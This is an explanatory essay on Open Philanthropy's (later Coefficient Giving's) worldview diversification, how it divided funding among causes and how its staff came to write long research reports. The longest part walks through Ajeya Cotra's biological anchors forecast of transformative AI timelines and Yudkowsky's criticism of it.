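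Karnofsky also hoped that variety would make the foundation's track record more informative. A funder who backs a single long shot may fail despite good judgement or succeed by luck, while one who backs ten can hope for at least one success. The benefit is limited, because ten independent causes that each had a 10% chance of success would all fail about 35% of the time. Karnofsky noted that the number of bets was small and that similar reasoning lay behind all of them.

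He did not recommend diversification to everyone. Someone donating $100 or even $100,000 a year gives too little to run into diminishing returns, and someone highly confident in one cause has no reason to support the others.

### The three worldviews of 2018

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had no formula for dividing its money. Staff compared grants roughly with cash transfers and could afford to fund everything that looked strong by the standards of its cause. They expected giving to grow a great deal, however, and in a 2018 update Open Philanthropy described a more systematic plan. It would divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants, and it named three main worldviews:

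- Long-termists rate a grant by how much it improves the odds that civilisation goes well in the long run.
- Near-termists with a human-centric view rate a grant by how much it helps people over a shorter period, such as the next 50 years.
- Near-termists with an animal-inclusive view use a similar period but count most of the relevant fish, birds and mammals as at least 1% as important as a person.

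Karnofsky, who wrote the update, also considered separate buckets for sequence and cluster thinking, but he left this out for the time being.

The obvious alternative was to give each view a probability and calculate an average value for a chicken. Karnofsky showed that the result depends on the unit of measurement. A funder might think there is a 50% chance that a chicken's welfare counts 1% as much as a person's, and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing. If it counts for nothing, a person is worth an astronomical number of chickens, say one trillion.

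| | Animal-inclusive view (50%) | Human-centric view (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one chicken, measured in people | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Value of one person, measured in chickens | 100 | 1 trillion | about 500 billion |

The first average makes a person worth 200 chickens, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens is better than one that gives the same help to 1,000 people. The second makes a person worth about 500 billion chickens, so the grant that helps people is far better. Both rows use the same beliefs and differ only in whether the funder holds the value of a person or of a chicken fixed. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive, because more value does seem to be at stake in the world under the animal-inclusive view, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

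Some people take the human-centric view because they distrust numerical guesses about the moral weight of animals. A funder who settles the matter by averaging such guesses assumes from the start that these people are wrong.

Karnofsky also thought that using a common measure would sometimes mean rejecting grants it seemed wrong to refuse. In his example, cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 chicken life-years per dollar, and each of these counts as 0.5% of a human life-year, so a dollar does as much good as improving 5 human life-years. Ordinary human charities spend $500 to improve one human life-year. A treatment for a rare disease would improve 2 million human life-years for $1 million, or 2 per dollar, which is 1,000 times better than the ordinary human charities but less than half as good as the campaigns. Karnofsky had a strong intuition that the foundation should fund the treatment anyway,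 and separate buckets would allow this.

### How large each share should be

Open Philanthropy didn't intend to make the buckets equal. Staff would consider how likely they were to endorse each worldview after long reflection, and how much good was at stake if it was right. They would also imagine "fairness agreements" between worldviews. For instance, long-termists and near-termists might agree that the long-termist share would rise if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be above one level and fall if it was below another.

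It is hard to say what the parties would have expected before making such a deal. Cotra gave the example of factory farming, where judging whether more animals are harmed than one should have expected depends on the starting expectation. She preferred to use what people at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had thought when they began, around 2010, and to give more money to worldviews whose opportunities had since surprised them. Wiblin, who was interviewing her, found that starting point arbitrary. Cotra suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the money through fairness agreements.

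In its 2018 plan, Open Philanthropy tentatively expected to recommend at least 50% of all available capital for the long-termist buckets. The research programme meant to inform the allocation would examine how well founded such shares were. Open Philanthropy also expected to give at least $50 million a year each to policy work and scientific research, partly to gain experience in those fields.

About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which for the near future meant GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky admitted that he had no fully satisfying argument for this share. He thought people would rightly trust a foundation more if it made costly and obviously well-meant gifts, and other board members worried that without such gifts they might deceive themselves about their more ambitious projects. He felt that less than 1% was clearly too little and more than 50% too much. For 2017, the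 calculation led to $75 million for GiveWell's top charities. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who funded Good Ventures, kept the final decision on all the shares.

Under this plan the foundation no longer had a single benchmark for every grant. Staff would compare a long-termist grant with the last dollar they expected to spend on long-termist work, and never with a grant for bed nets.

### Gains from trade

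In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), Nuño Sempere objected to a funder giving each cause a fixed amount every year. He imagined two causes, one producing units of "green" and the other units of "red". In one year the funder chooses 10 greens over 2 reds and 3 reds over 5 greens, so it must value a green at between 0.2 and 0.6 reds. The next year the opportunities change but the budgets don't, and the funder's choices can imply a value outside that range.

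This inconsistency wastes money. Suppose that an extra $1 million buys 10 greens or 2 reds in the first year, and 4 greens or 6 reds in the second. The funder could move $1 million from red to green in the first year and the same amount back in the second. It would end up with 6 more greens and 4 more reds for the same total cost.

Readers replied that a fixed annual budget causes the same waste within a single worldview, and that much of it disappears if money can be saved or borrowed from that worldview's future budget. Open Philanthropy's buckets already allowed saving. Borrowing from another worldview's budget is riskier. If people worried about AI became more alarmed every year, they could keep borrowing from the farm animal budget and never repay it, even though separate budgets are supposed to protect animal work in case the alarm is mistaken. Charities also struggle to operate when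 their funding swings widely from year to year.

Sempere regarded trading between worldviews as a workaround. He thought a foundation would do better to estimate how much it values progress in one cause against another, and guessed that improving such estimates would cost less than $10 million. But he wrote that this kind of comparison is not yet possible, and that estimates for speculative long-term work are very rudimentary. His objection is convincing against rigid yearly budgets but weaker against buckets in general, because a funder can't make a profitable trade without some idea of what each side gains.

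The research group Rethink Priorities has studied what bargains supporters of different worldviews might make. Two sides could compromise on a project that is neither's favourite, but in the simplest case each has to find it at least half as good as its own favourite. Such projects will be rare when one side wants to help chickens and the other wants to help future generations. Supporters could also make bets. For example, supporters of global health might lend money to supporters of AI safety, who would repay more than they borrowed if AI did not progress rapidly.

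Such a bet is hard to enforce. If AI progress stalled, donors might abandon AI safety and leave it unable to pay, or a new pandemic threat might seem more urgent than an old promise. A single foundation can enforce the terms because it controls both budgets. The "bargain" is then a rule the foundation imposes on itself, and its staff still have to judge what each side would have accepted.

### Whether the worldviews are the right ones

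Other critics accepted the idea of buckets but disputed how Open Philanthropy had defined them or divided money among them. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* argues that animal work is so much more cost-effective that its share should grow, over several years, towards a majority of neartermist funding.

Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing grants, replied in 2023 that the foundation estimated the gap in returns between the next animal grant and the next human one to be within a factor of ten. The critics had estimated a factor of about a thousand. The figure of 200 hens per dollar came from the first successful campaigns, and the foundation had since funded many of the best opportunities. It also gave animals less moral weight than the critics did. Oehlsen considered a factor of ten well within the margin of error, but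 she did not publish the numbers behind the estimate, so outsiders couldn't check them. She added that staff were unsure whether they should equalise returns between human and animal work.

The philosopher Richard Chappell thought the human-centric near-termist worldview had weak foundations. He believed few careful thinkers should be very uncertain about whether to ignore animals or future people. He proposed three buckets instead: reducing suffering as such, reliably building up humanity's capacities, and long shots with enormous potential. Global health would belong in the second, because healthy people contribute to growth and to later generations. The main uncertainty would then be how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value.

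Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a fund with this aim would look very different from existing global health programmes. It might favour people likely to be productive over the very poorest, or try to raise birth rates as well as reduce infant deaths. Chappell answered that the much lower cost of saving a life in poor countries probably outweighs differences in productivity. Another reader observed that many donors simply value saving human lives, and that a foundation with this motive should state it openly instead of looking for another justification. Chappell responded that he was trying to change the foundation's beliefs, not describe them. His buckets give global health a more principled defence, but only if its long-term benefits are as reliable as he supposes.

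### Coefficient Giving's current approach

Since the foundation changed its name in 2025, outside donors have been able to support its funds individually. For donors who want advice on dividing a large sum, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which updates the 2016 argument, describes four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Scientific progress is now a worldview in its own right, whereas in 2018 it received its own money largely for practical reasons.

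The order of the arguments has also changed. Karnofsky began with expected value in 2016, whereas Coefficient Giving now considers its strongest argument to be that worldviews may have no common scale for comparing them, a position it calls controversial. It generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that it will therefore fail to do the most good by any single standard. This defence is more candid than the example of the ten worldviews, which seemed to avoid that drawback.

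In practice, Coefficient Giving does not treat all its causes as incomparable. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the organisation had directed over $1 billion in 2025 and had historically tried to equalise the return on the last dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas". Comparing returns across causes requires at least a rough common measure. Berger also acknowledged that some budget decisions still set one worldview directly against another.

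Coefficient Giving first committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, then raised this to $1 billion in July, as it announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It described the increase as a one-off surge. The 10% planned in 2018 was a share of all available capital, so a single year's giving can't show whether the foundation has kept to it.

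## 2016 to 2019: how Open Philanthropy came to write long reports

How much money Open Philanthropy should allocate to each worldview depended partly on facts. For long-termist giving, one of the most important was how soon transformative AI might arrive. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy had an estimate but could show the public little of the evidence behind it. Over the next three years, its staff worked out how to investigate such beliefs and publish the results.

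### The 2016 estimate

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered this figure moderately robust and was highly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would give at least 1%.

Karnofsky wanted people to be able to judge later whether transformative AI had arrived, so he described three developments that would probably count. The first was AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that transforms the world. The second was AI that could perform the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, or account for over half of all wages, for about what it costs to employ people. The third was AI technology, such as surveillance or weapons, that drove a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. He admitted that these descriptions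 still left plenty of room for judgement.

In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that the foundation would put more into AI that year than into any other cause, mainly in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, AI would have stayed a focus area but with lower priority. He considered 20 years urgent for a philanthropist because new research fields grow slowly.

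The evidence for the 10% figure was mostly private. Karnofsky looked at surveys of AI researchers. In the one he found most useful, the median answer for when there would be a 10% chance of machines doing most human professions was 2024, and the mean was 2034. He gave this little weight because he suspected people had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three friends, the AI researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were working with three other researchers on a list of the main unsolved problems in AI research. The list didn't look especially long, and no problem on it clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together, the researchers' views pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

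Karnofsky wrote that he would have given a much lower figure if the list had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had been more doubtful. He also thought he could tell a 10% chance from a 5% one. For example, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. But he didn't expect to convince outsiders, because his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations". Readers had to take his word for the quality of those conversations, and a handful of early-career researchers could easily have shared the same mistakes.

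### An early report on animal consciousness

Luke Muehlhauser, who had answered Karnofsky's criticisms of the Singularity Institute in 2012, by then worked for Open Philanthropy. His *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking* (2017) discussed probabilities that are harder to act on than a coin flip. The 10% chance of transformative AI combined many kinds of evidence with gut feeling, and he didn't know how to make it much more precise. He would also have bet that chimpanzees are conscious, at odds implying a probability above 85%, although he couldn't say clearly what "conscious" meant. He worried that people can't capture everything they know about such questions by asking themselves for a probability.

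*2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examines which beings are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter morally. The question was relevant to Open Philanthropy because it was unsure whether to fund work on the welfare of fish. The report runs to about 140,000 words, most of them in appendices and footnotes. Muehlhauser warned readers not to mistake its length for expertise, since he was not a specialist and had surveyed many subjects shallowly. He covered so many because nobody knew which evidence was relevant.

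Muehlhauser put the chance that an animal has a kind of consciousness he would care about at 90% for chimpanzees, 80% for chickens, 70% for rainbow trout and 25% for fruit flies. He called these numbers "made-up". He started with his intuitions and only afterwards worked out what seemed to influence them, such as an animal's number of neurons and its evolutionary distance from humans. After training he was well calibrated on trivia questions, but he had no systematic evidence that he was calibrated about anything else. He published the numbers partly because people already act as if they had such probabilities when they treat fish differently from rocks. He also thought numbers would help others disagree with him productively.

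The report did affect grants. Muehlhauser had hoped to find a good reason to draw a line, perhaps between animals with and without a cortex, but he found none. His probability that trout are conscious was only an eighth lower than his probability for chickens, and people kill far more fish. The foundation decided to look into fish welfare months before he published, and by late June it had recommended more than $1 million in fish welfare grants, according to Muehlhauser (2017), in *AMA about Open Philanthropy's new report on consciousness and moral patienthood*. The comparison between trout and chickens is easier to trust than the probabilities, because a mistake that raised or lowered both by the same proportion would cancel out. It doesn't settle how much a conscious fish matters compared with a conscious chicken, which Muehlhauser left for later.

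### Reasoning transparency

In December 2017, Muehlhauser (2017) set out the foundation's norm for such documents in *Reasoning Transparency*. He started from the premise that readers want to know how much an analysis should change their minds. He asked authors to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, to show which considerations matter most, and to state how confident they are in each major claim and why.

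Muehlhauser wanted authors to tell readers what kind of support a claim has, which can be anything from a careful reading of several studies to a source the author no longer remembers. In a report on insomnia, he had written that one way of measuring sleep "supposedly" agreed with the standard laboratory method, and added that he hadn't checked. He had also found about 70 systematic reviews of insomnia treatments and thought the list was fairly complete. In a footnote, he said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews of a specified kind, which readers could test by searching the literature.

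Muehlhauser also recommended giving page numbers and quotations, sharing data and calculations, and publishing notes from interviews. This takes a lot of work. GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation had 125 endnotes, and he thought most analysts shouldn't go that far. Open Philanthropy had decided that explaining nearly all of its reasoning to the public suited GiveWell but not a foundation. A few long reports on important questions fitted this more selective approach.

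Reasoning transparency requires authors to be honest about how confident they are, but an author can do this and still be badly calibrated. Muehlhauser used Karnofsky's 2016 post as a good example of the norm because it gave probabilities and admitted that much of the reasoning was missing. The norm improves accuracy mainly by giving critics specific claims to check.

### Worldview investigations

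Open Philanthropy spent much of 2018 recruiting, and by December it had hired five full-time research staff. In April 2019 it published *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, in which Karnofsky described a new programme for them called "worldview investigations". Staff would identify debatable beliefs that strongly affected the foundation's priorities, examine the arguments on both sides and open those arguments to criticism. His example was the belief that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036.

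Karnofsky hoped to learn whether such beliefs were right. He wrote that it would be a major benefit if the foundation changed its mind or if people who disagreed changed theirs. His best guess was that staff would write long reports, but he hadn't settled on this and also considered reports by contractors and recorded conversations. Nick Beckstead led the work, which aimed to produce fairly thorough write-ups of at least one or two key beliefs by 2020, though these might not be ready for the public.

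Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, so the foundation had to decide which worldviews and causes would receive most of the growth in giving. Of the factual questions that could change that decision, AI timelines seemed the most urgent, and staff wanted a firmer basis for estimating them than Karnofsky's conversations from 2016.

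### The parts of a report

A typical report starts from a question whose answer could change how the funder spends its money, as the question about fish did. This discourages the author from spending months on details that wouldn't change any decision. It also shows readers that the funder takes the question seriously. But a foundation that already supports AI safety has some incentive to find the problem urgent.

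The author then splits the question into parts that are easier to estimate, which lets critics dispute a single number, as Karnofsky had noted in 2014. Cotra (2021), in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, pointed out that critics can also suggest a better structure for the model. The hardest disagreements are over how much weight to give competing considerations, and in her experience most of the large, lasting disputes about AI are of this kind. Splitting up a question helps least with these disputes. It can also make a conclusion more persuasive than it should be, because a reader who accepts a dozen solid steps may hardly notice the one that is a guess.

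Stated credences let people check the author's calibration later, but they can also make an intuition look like a measurement, which is why Muehlhauser repeatedly said he had made his numbers up. Many authors add a spreadsheet or an interactive model that lets readers enter their own assumptions and see which ones affect the result most. But a model can calculate correctly from poor inputs, and it looks more scientific than a paragraph of opinion.

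Outside reviews help catch mistakes, and publishing them lets readers see objections that the author rejected. For example, Open Philanthropy published economists' reviews of Tom Davidson's 2021 report on economic growth, including his exchanges with sceptics. Well-known reviewers also make a report seem more authoritative, even when they disagree with it. Muehlhauser spent dozens of hours revising his consciousness report in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds very different views on the subject. A few other experts he had hoped to hear from told him they weren't interested. If experts decline because they think the whole approach is wrong, readers never see the most basic objections.

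Finally, authors list what they didn't check. Muehlhauser listed 19 things he had considered doing but didn't have time for, including getting comments from more specialists and making the best possible case that insects are conscious. Such a list shows where further work might change the conclusion. It also makes the author seem trustworthy, so readers may trust the report's claims more even though the list adds no evidence for them.

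### Who wrote the AI reports

People often describe the AI reports as commissioned, which suggests that outside consultants wrote them. In fact the authors of the main ones worked for the foundation. A list of staff writings that Open Philanthropy published in 2024 includes:

- Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020)
- Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2023), a shorter version of a 2021 report
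- Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) and *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023)

The foundation added that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagreed. Even so, employees are less independent than outside authors. Cotra's report also wasn't a fully separate check on the 2016 estimate, because she built on ideas from the foundation's technical advisers, particularly Paul Christiano and Amodei, one of the friends whose judgement Karnofsky had relied on.

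### What it was like to write one

These reports took a long time. Muehlhauser spent more than a year on consciousness. Cotra had an internal draft on AI timelines by November 2019, began a public version in January 2020 and gave herself until 9 March to write it. She released it, still as a draft, that September. She told 80,000 Hours that she had planned a simpler assessment of the advisers' arguments, and that all of the foundation's work on timelines had grown the same way. In established academic fields, newcomers learn how much work makes a publishable paper, but she had no such standard for deciding when to stop.

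The delay made Cotra's report less useful. She had written it for academics who doubted that powerful AI could come soon, but before she published it, OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, and some of those academics came to think her dates were too late.

She also described a habit she called "defensive writing". The most important number in her model was the amount of computation needed to train a transformative AI system with 2020 methods, and it was also the hardest to defend. She was tempted to write about hardware instead, where she could say things that "didn't sound stupid". She wrote ten pages introducing machine learning theory, although the result depended much more on a messy question that no textbook covered. She wanted to dilute the speculation with facts and show experts that she knew the subject. Her account is direct evidence that a wish to look credible can make such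 reports longer.

Worrying about exacting readers also improved the report. Cotra had been treating the computation needed to train transformative AI as a fixed amount. While working out how to present this, she became preoccupied with the fact that the amount falls as algorithms improve, and she rebuilt the model to allow for it.

She still felt pressure to produce the right number. She could set out every argument well and still weigh them badly, and small differences in the weights changed the answer a lot. For the sake of her mental health, she decided that her job was to build a clear model that other people could put their own numbers into.

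Her own estimate for 2036 was 12–15%, consistent with Karnofsky's "at least 10%" but lower than her earlier guess of 20–25%. Although her timelines had lengthened, she told Wiblin that the work had made transformative AI feel more real to her and, if anything, more frightening.

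## 2020: the biological anchors report on AI timelines

Cotra (2020) wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* to put AI timelines on a firmer basis than Karnofsky's 2016 estimate. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when someone would be able to pay for it. She announced the draft on LessWrong in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she wrote that the numbers were still "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread its charts on Facebook or Twitter. The draft is over 200 pages long with appendices. The research group Epoch AI thought that few people had read all of it, although it had already informed work on AI governance.

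Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. She then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how quickly the computation a rich buyer could afford would grow. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she discussed using the date when training becomes affordable as a stand-in for the date when transformative AI arrives.

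### The computation of a brain

Cotra could not tell from the AI systems of 2020 how much computation would be enough, so she started from biology. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had consulted more than 30 experts for a separate Open Philanthropy report on how powerful a computer must be to match the human brain. He measured power in FLOP (floating point operations) per second. A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

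Carlsmith compared four methods. The most direct is to count what the brain's parts do. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating the whole brain takes about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina. He calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit, and he considered how much information brain cells send one another.

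He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. A computer that powerful would still need the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create.

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative system built with 2020 methods would be about ten times less efficient and would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes the system to do as much thinking as a human does in one second.

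### From running a system to training it

Training takes far more computation than running the finished system, because the system has to practise. For most of her anchors, Cotra estimated the total with one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per subjective second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. K × P^α is the number of pieces of experience the network needs to learn. Cotra used values of about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, based on earlier machine learning results. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, while one that learns to run a company might get it only after years.

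A transformative network might have 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and a horizon of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds. It would need 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴, pieces of experience. Multiplying this by 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and 32,000 seconds gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median for this case was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴, because she combined whole probability distributions rather than just their central values.

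The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought networks trained over short horizons could do much useful work, such as answering customer service calls or completing code. But a system that transforms the economy would probably have to learn unfamiliar jobs about as quickly as people do, and existing methods learned far more slowly. AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, practised for 400,000 subjective years, whereas professional players need only a few. Cotra suspected that animals evolved their ability to learn through selection over generations that lasted months or years. If so, training an AI to learn that well might require equally long horizons.

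Cotra also saw several ways round the problem. People could reward behaviour that tends to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. Researchers could split a long task into short steps. Some skills might carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, yet it beat strong human players in matches that last about 20. She therefore treated any horizon from one second to several years as plausible.

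### The anchors and their weights

Cotra used six biological comparisons, or anchors, and assigned each a probability. Three assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and differ only in the horizon, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the network improves its performance.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
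| Lifetime | What one brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network with a horizon of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Network with a horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Network with a horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
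| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, to a median of 10²⁷, because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for instance, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. She then ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and gave less weight to amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷. She argued that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative system, or at least a hugely profitable one. This raised the median to 10²⁸. The argument is reasonable for amounts that companies had tried, but weaker for amounts a thousand times larger, because a company would have had to pay for the training run before anyone had shown that the idea worked.

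The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed but limits the network to about 750 million parameters, because the human genome holds about 750 million bytes. Cotra was sceptical that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She found the anchor more plausible as a rough guide to how much of a network's training needs a long horizon.

Cotra estimated evolution's computation by multiplying about 10¹⁶ seconds, the time since the first neurons, by 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the animals alive at a typical moment. The second number assumes 10²¹ creatures, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs 10,000 FLOP per second. The estimate leaves out the environment the animals lived in, which could take far more computation to simulate. On the other hand, engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution's waste. Cotra pointed out that AlphaStar had used less computation than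 she estimated for one second of evolution, yet it could do much more than the first animals with neurons.

She set the weights partly by working down from the anchors that required the most compute. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less would be. She assigned 65% to the four anchors requiring the least compute, which left 15% for the long horizon and 10% for evolution. She admitted that the weights depended on intuitions that differ from person to person, and she thought someone could defend one third instead of her 80%.

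### Prices, spending and algorithms

*Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) explains the other half of the model. In that half, Cotra projected the price of computation, the most anyone would spend on it and the efficiency of algorithms. The effects of these three trends multiply, and each levels off.

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and twice as much every 2.5 years after that, up to a limit of 10²⁴. She supported this with a list of possible gains over about 20 years: a factor of 3 from better transistors, a factor of 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and a factor of 2 from each of three kinds of savings in making and selling chips. Together these come to 144, somewhat less than the 256 that doubling every 2.5 years would give. She thought hardware was probably the least informed part of her forecast.

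AlphaStar's final training run had cost about $1 million, the most for any published system at the time. Cotra expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and the cost to double every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy's GDP. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had each cost about 0.5% of US GDP for four years, and she expected AI to be more valuable than either.

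The best evidence on algorithmic progress came from image recognition, where the computation needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor. She also capped the total gain, from a factor of 100 for the anchors requiring the least computation to 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

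### From the medium horizon to a date

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, is an example of how these numbers produce a date. To keep the arithmetic simple, each trend in this example continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit, rather than slowing gradually as in Cotra's model.

1. Training takes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. For this anchor the amount halves every two years, up to a total gain of 1,000. It reaches that limit around 2040 and stays at 3 × 10³¹.
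2. In 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. By 2045 this has doubled eight times, to about 10²⁰.
3. The largest budget is $1 billion in 2025. It also doubles eight times by 2045, to $256 billion. That is still below 1% of the American economy, which would be about $440 billion by then.
4. In 2045 the richest buyer can therefore afford 256 billion × 10²⁰, or about 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. This is just short of what training requires, and the buyer reaches the full amount a few months later.

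The model itself gives a slightly later date because real trends slow down before they reach a limit. The same simplified arithmetic gives about 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2036 for the short horizon, 2063 for the long horizon and the late 2070s for evolution. The largest anchor requires ten trillion times as much computation as the smallest, but their dates are only about 50 years apart because the amount of computation a buyer can afford grows exponentially. By the 2040s, a tenfold error in the estimate of the computation needed shifts the date by only about four years.

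Cotra did this for the whole distribution to get a probability for each year. Her best-guess inputs give about an 8% chance that the necessary computation is affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In her model, she assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if it takes more computation than evolution did.

These are probabilities that someone can afford the computation, not that someone has built the system. A company could have enough computing power but lack suitable training data, or someone could find a route to transformative AI that the model leaves out. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* therefore distinguishes the model's 46% for 2050 from Cotra's overall view, whose median was 2050.

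### Whether the model is sequence or cluster thinking

Cotra's weighted set of anchors looks like cluster thinking. She kept six anchors instead of choosing the best one and accepting whatever followed from it, and she reserved 10% of her probability for the possibility that all six were too low.

But cluster thinking needs separate perspectives, and the anchors are not very separate. Five of the six, with 80% of the weight, depend on the same estimate of the brain's computing speed. All six use the same projections of prices and spending, and all assume that computation is the main obstacle. If hardware progress stopped in 2030, every anchor's date would be wrong in the same direction. The model is sequence thinking because it is one long calculation, although one input, the amount of computation needed, is an average that explicitly reflects uncertainty.

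Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, saw this as a strength. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, he called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared its framework to a climate model. He thought people should start from Cotra's model and adjust it for whatever it left out, rather than average its date with one extrapolated from economic growth, as they often did. For example, someone who believed that data was the real obstacle could raise the training requirement and enter a trend for data collection. But starting from a single model gives up the protection that cluster thinking offers against an error in the framework.

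Open Philanthropy treated the report's result as one perspective among several. Karnofsky wrote in December 2021 that the report influenced his thinking about timelines more than anything except his trust in other people's views. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, he counted the method's complexity and many assumptions against it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Yudkowsky published a long attack on the report, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, much of it written as an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters and with Open Philanthropy. He argued that brains and evolution use computation so differently from AI researchers that the amounts they use don't constrain how much an AI will need. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, retold the point with nematodes, the tiny worms in Cotra's estimate of evolution's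 computation. In his version, scientists testing ideas in a laboratory and worms eating other worms are such different ways of designing something that it seems we can't learn how much computation one needs from how much the other used.

Yudkowsky's main historical example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had compared the brain with computers and predicted machines of human ability by about 2010. The example counts only partly against Cotra, because Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind, whereas most of Cotra's work concerned the much larger amount needed to train one. Her model corrects his mistake, but it is easy to add a correction after a forecast has failed, and in 2021 nobody could know whether such comparisons had missed anything else important.

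Yudkowsky also argued that the date was predictably too late. The model starts from 2020 algorithms and improves them steadily, but AI had also advanced through new ideas that replaced earlier methods. The model could not include ideas that nobody had discovered yet, and such ideas reduce the computation needed. In his view, forecasters who knew the date was likely to be too late for this reason should already have moved it earlier.

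In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Open Philanthropy answers that the model already includes algorithmic progress, and that readers can enter a higher rate without changing the result much. The worked example shows why that answer is weak. If the computation needed for the medium-horizon anchor halved every year instead of every two years, it would reach the thousandfold limit in 2030 rather than 2040, but training would still become affordable in about 2045. The rate hardly matters because progress reaches the limit before 2045 either way. If the limit were a factor of a million, the faster rate would bring the date forward to about 2037. A single discovery in the early 2020s that cut the computation needed by a factor of 1,000, followed by the usual steady progress, would move it to the mid-2030s.

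Some evidence in 2021 already suggested that the limit was too strict. Image recognition had become 44 times more efficient in seven years. At that pace, the total improvement allowed for the medium-horizon anchor over the whole century would take about 13 years. But researchers had worked directly on image recognition and could measure every improvement, which they couldn't do for a system that didn't exist.

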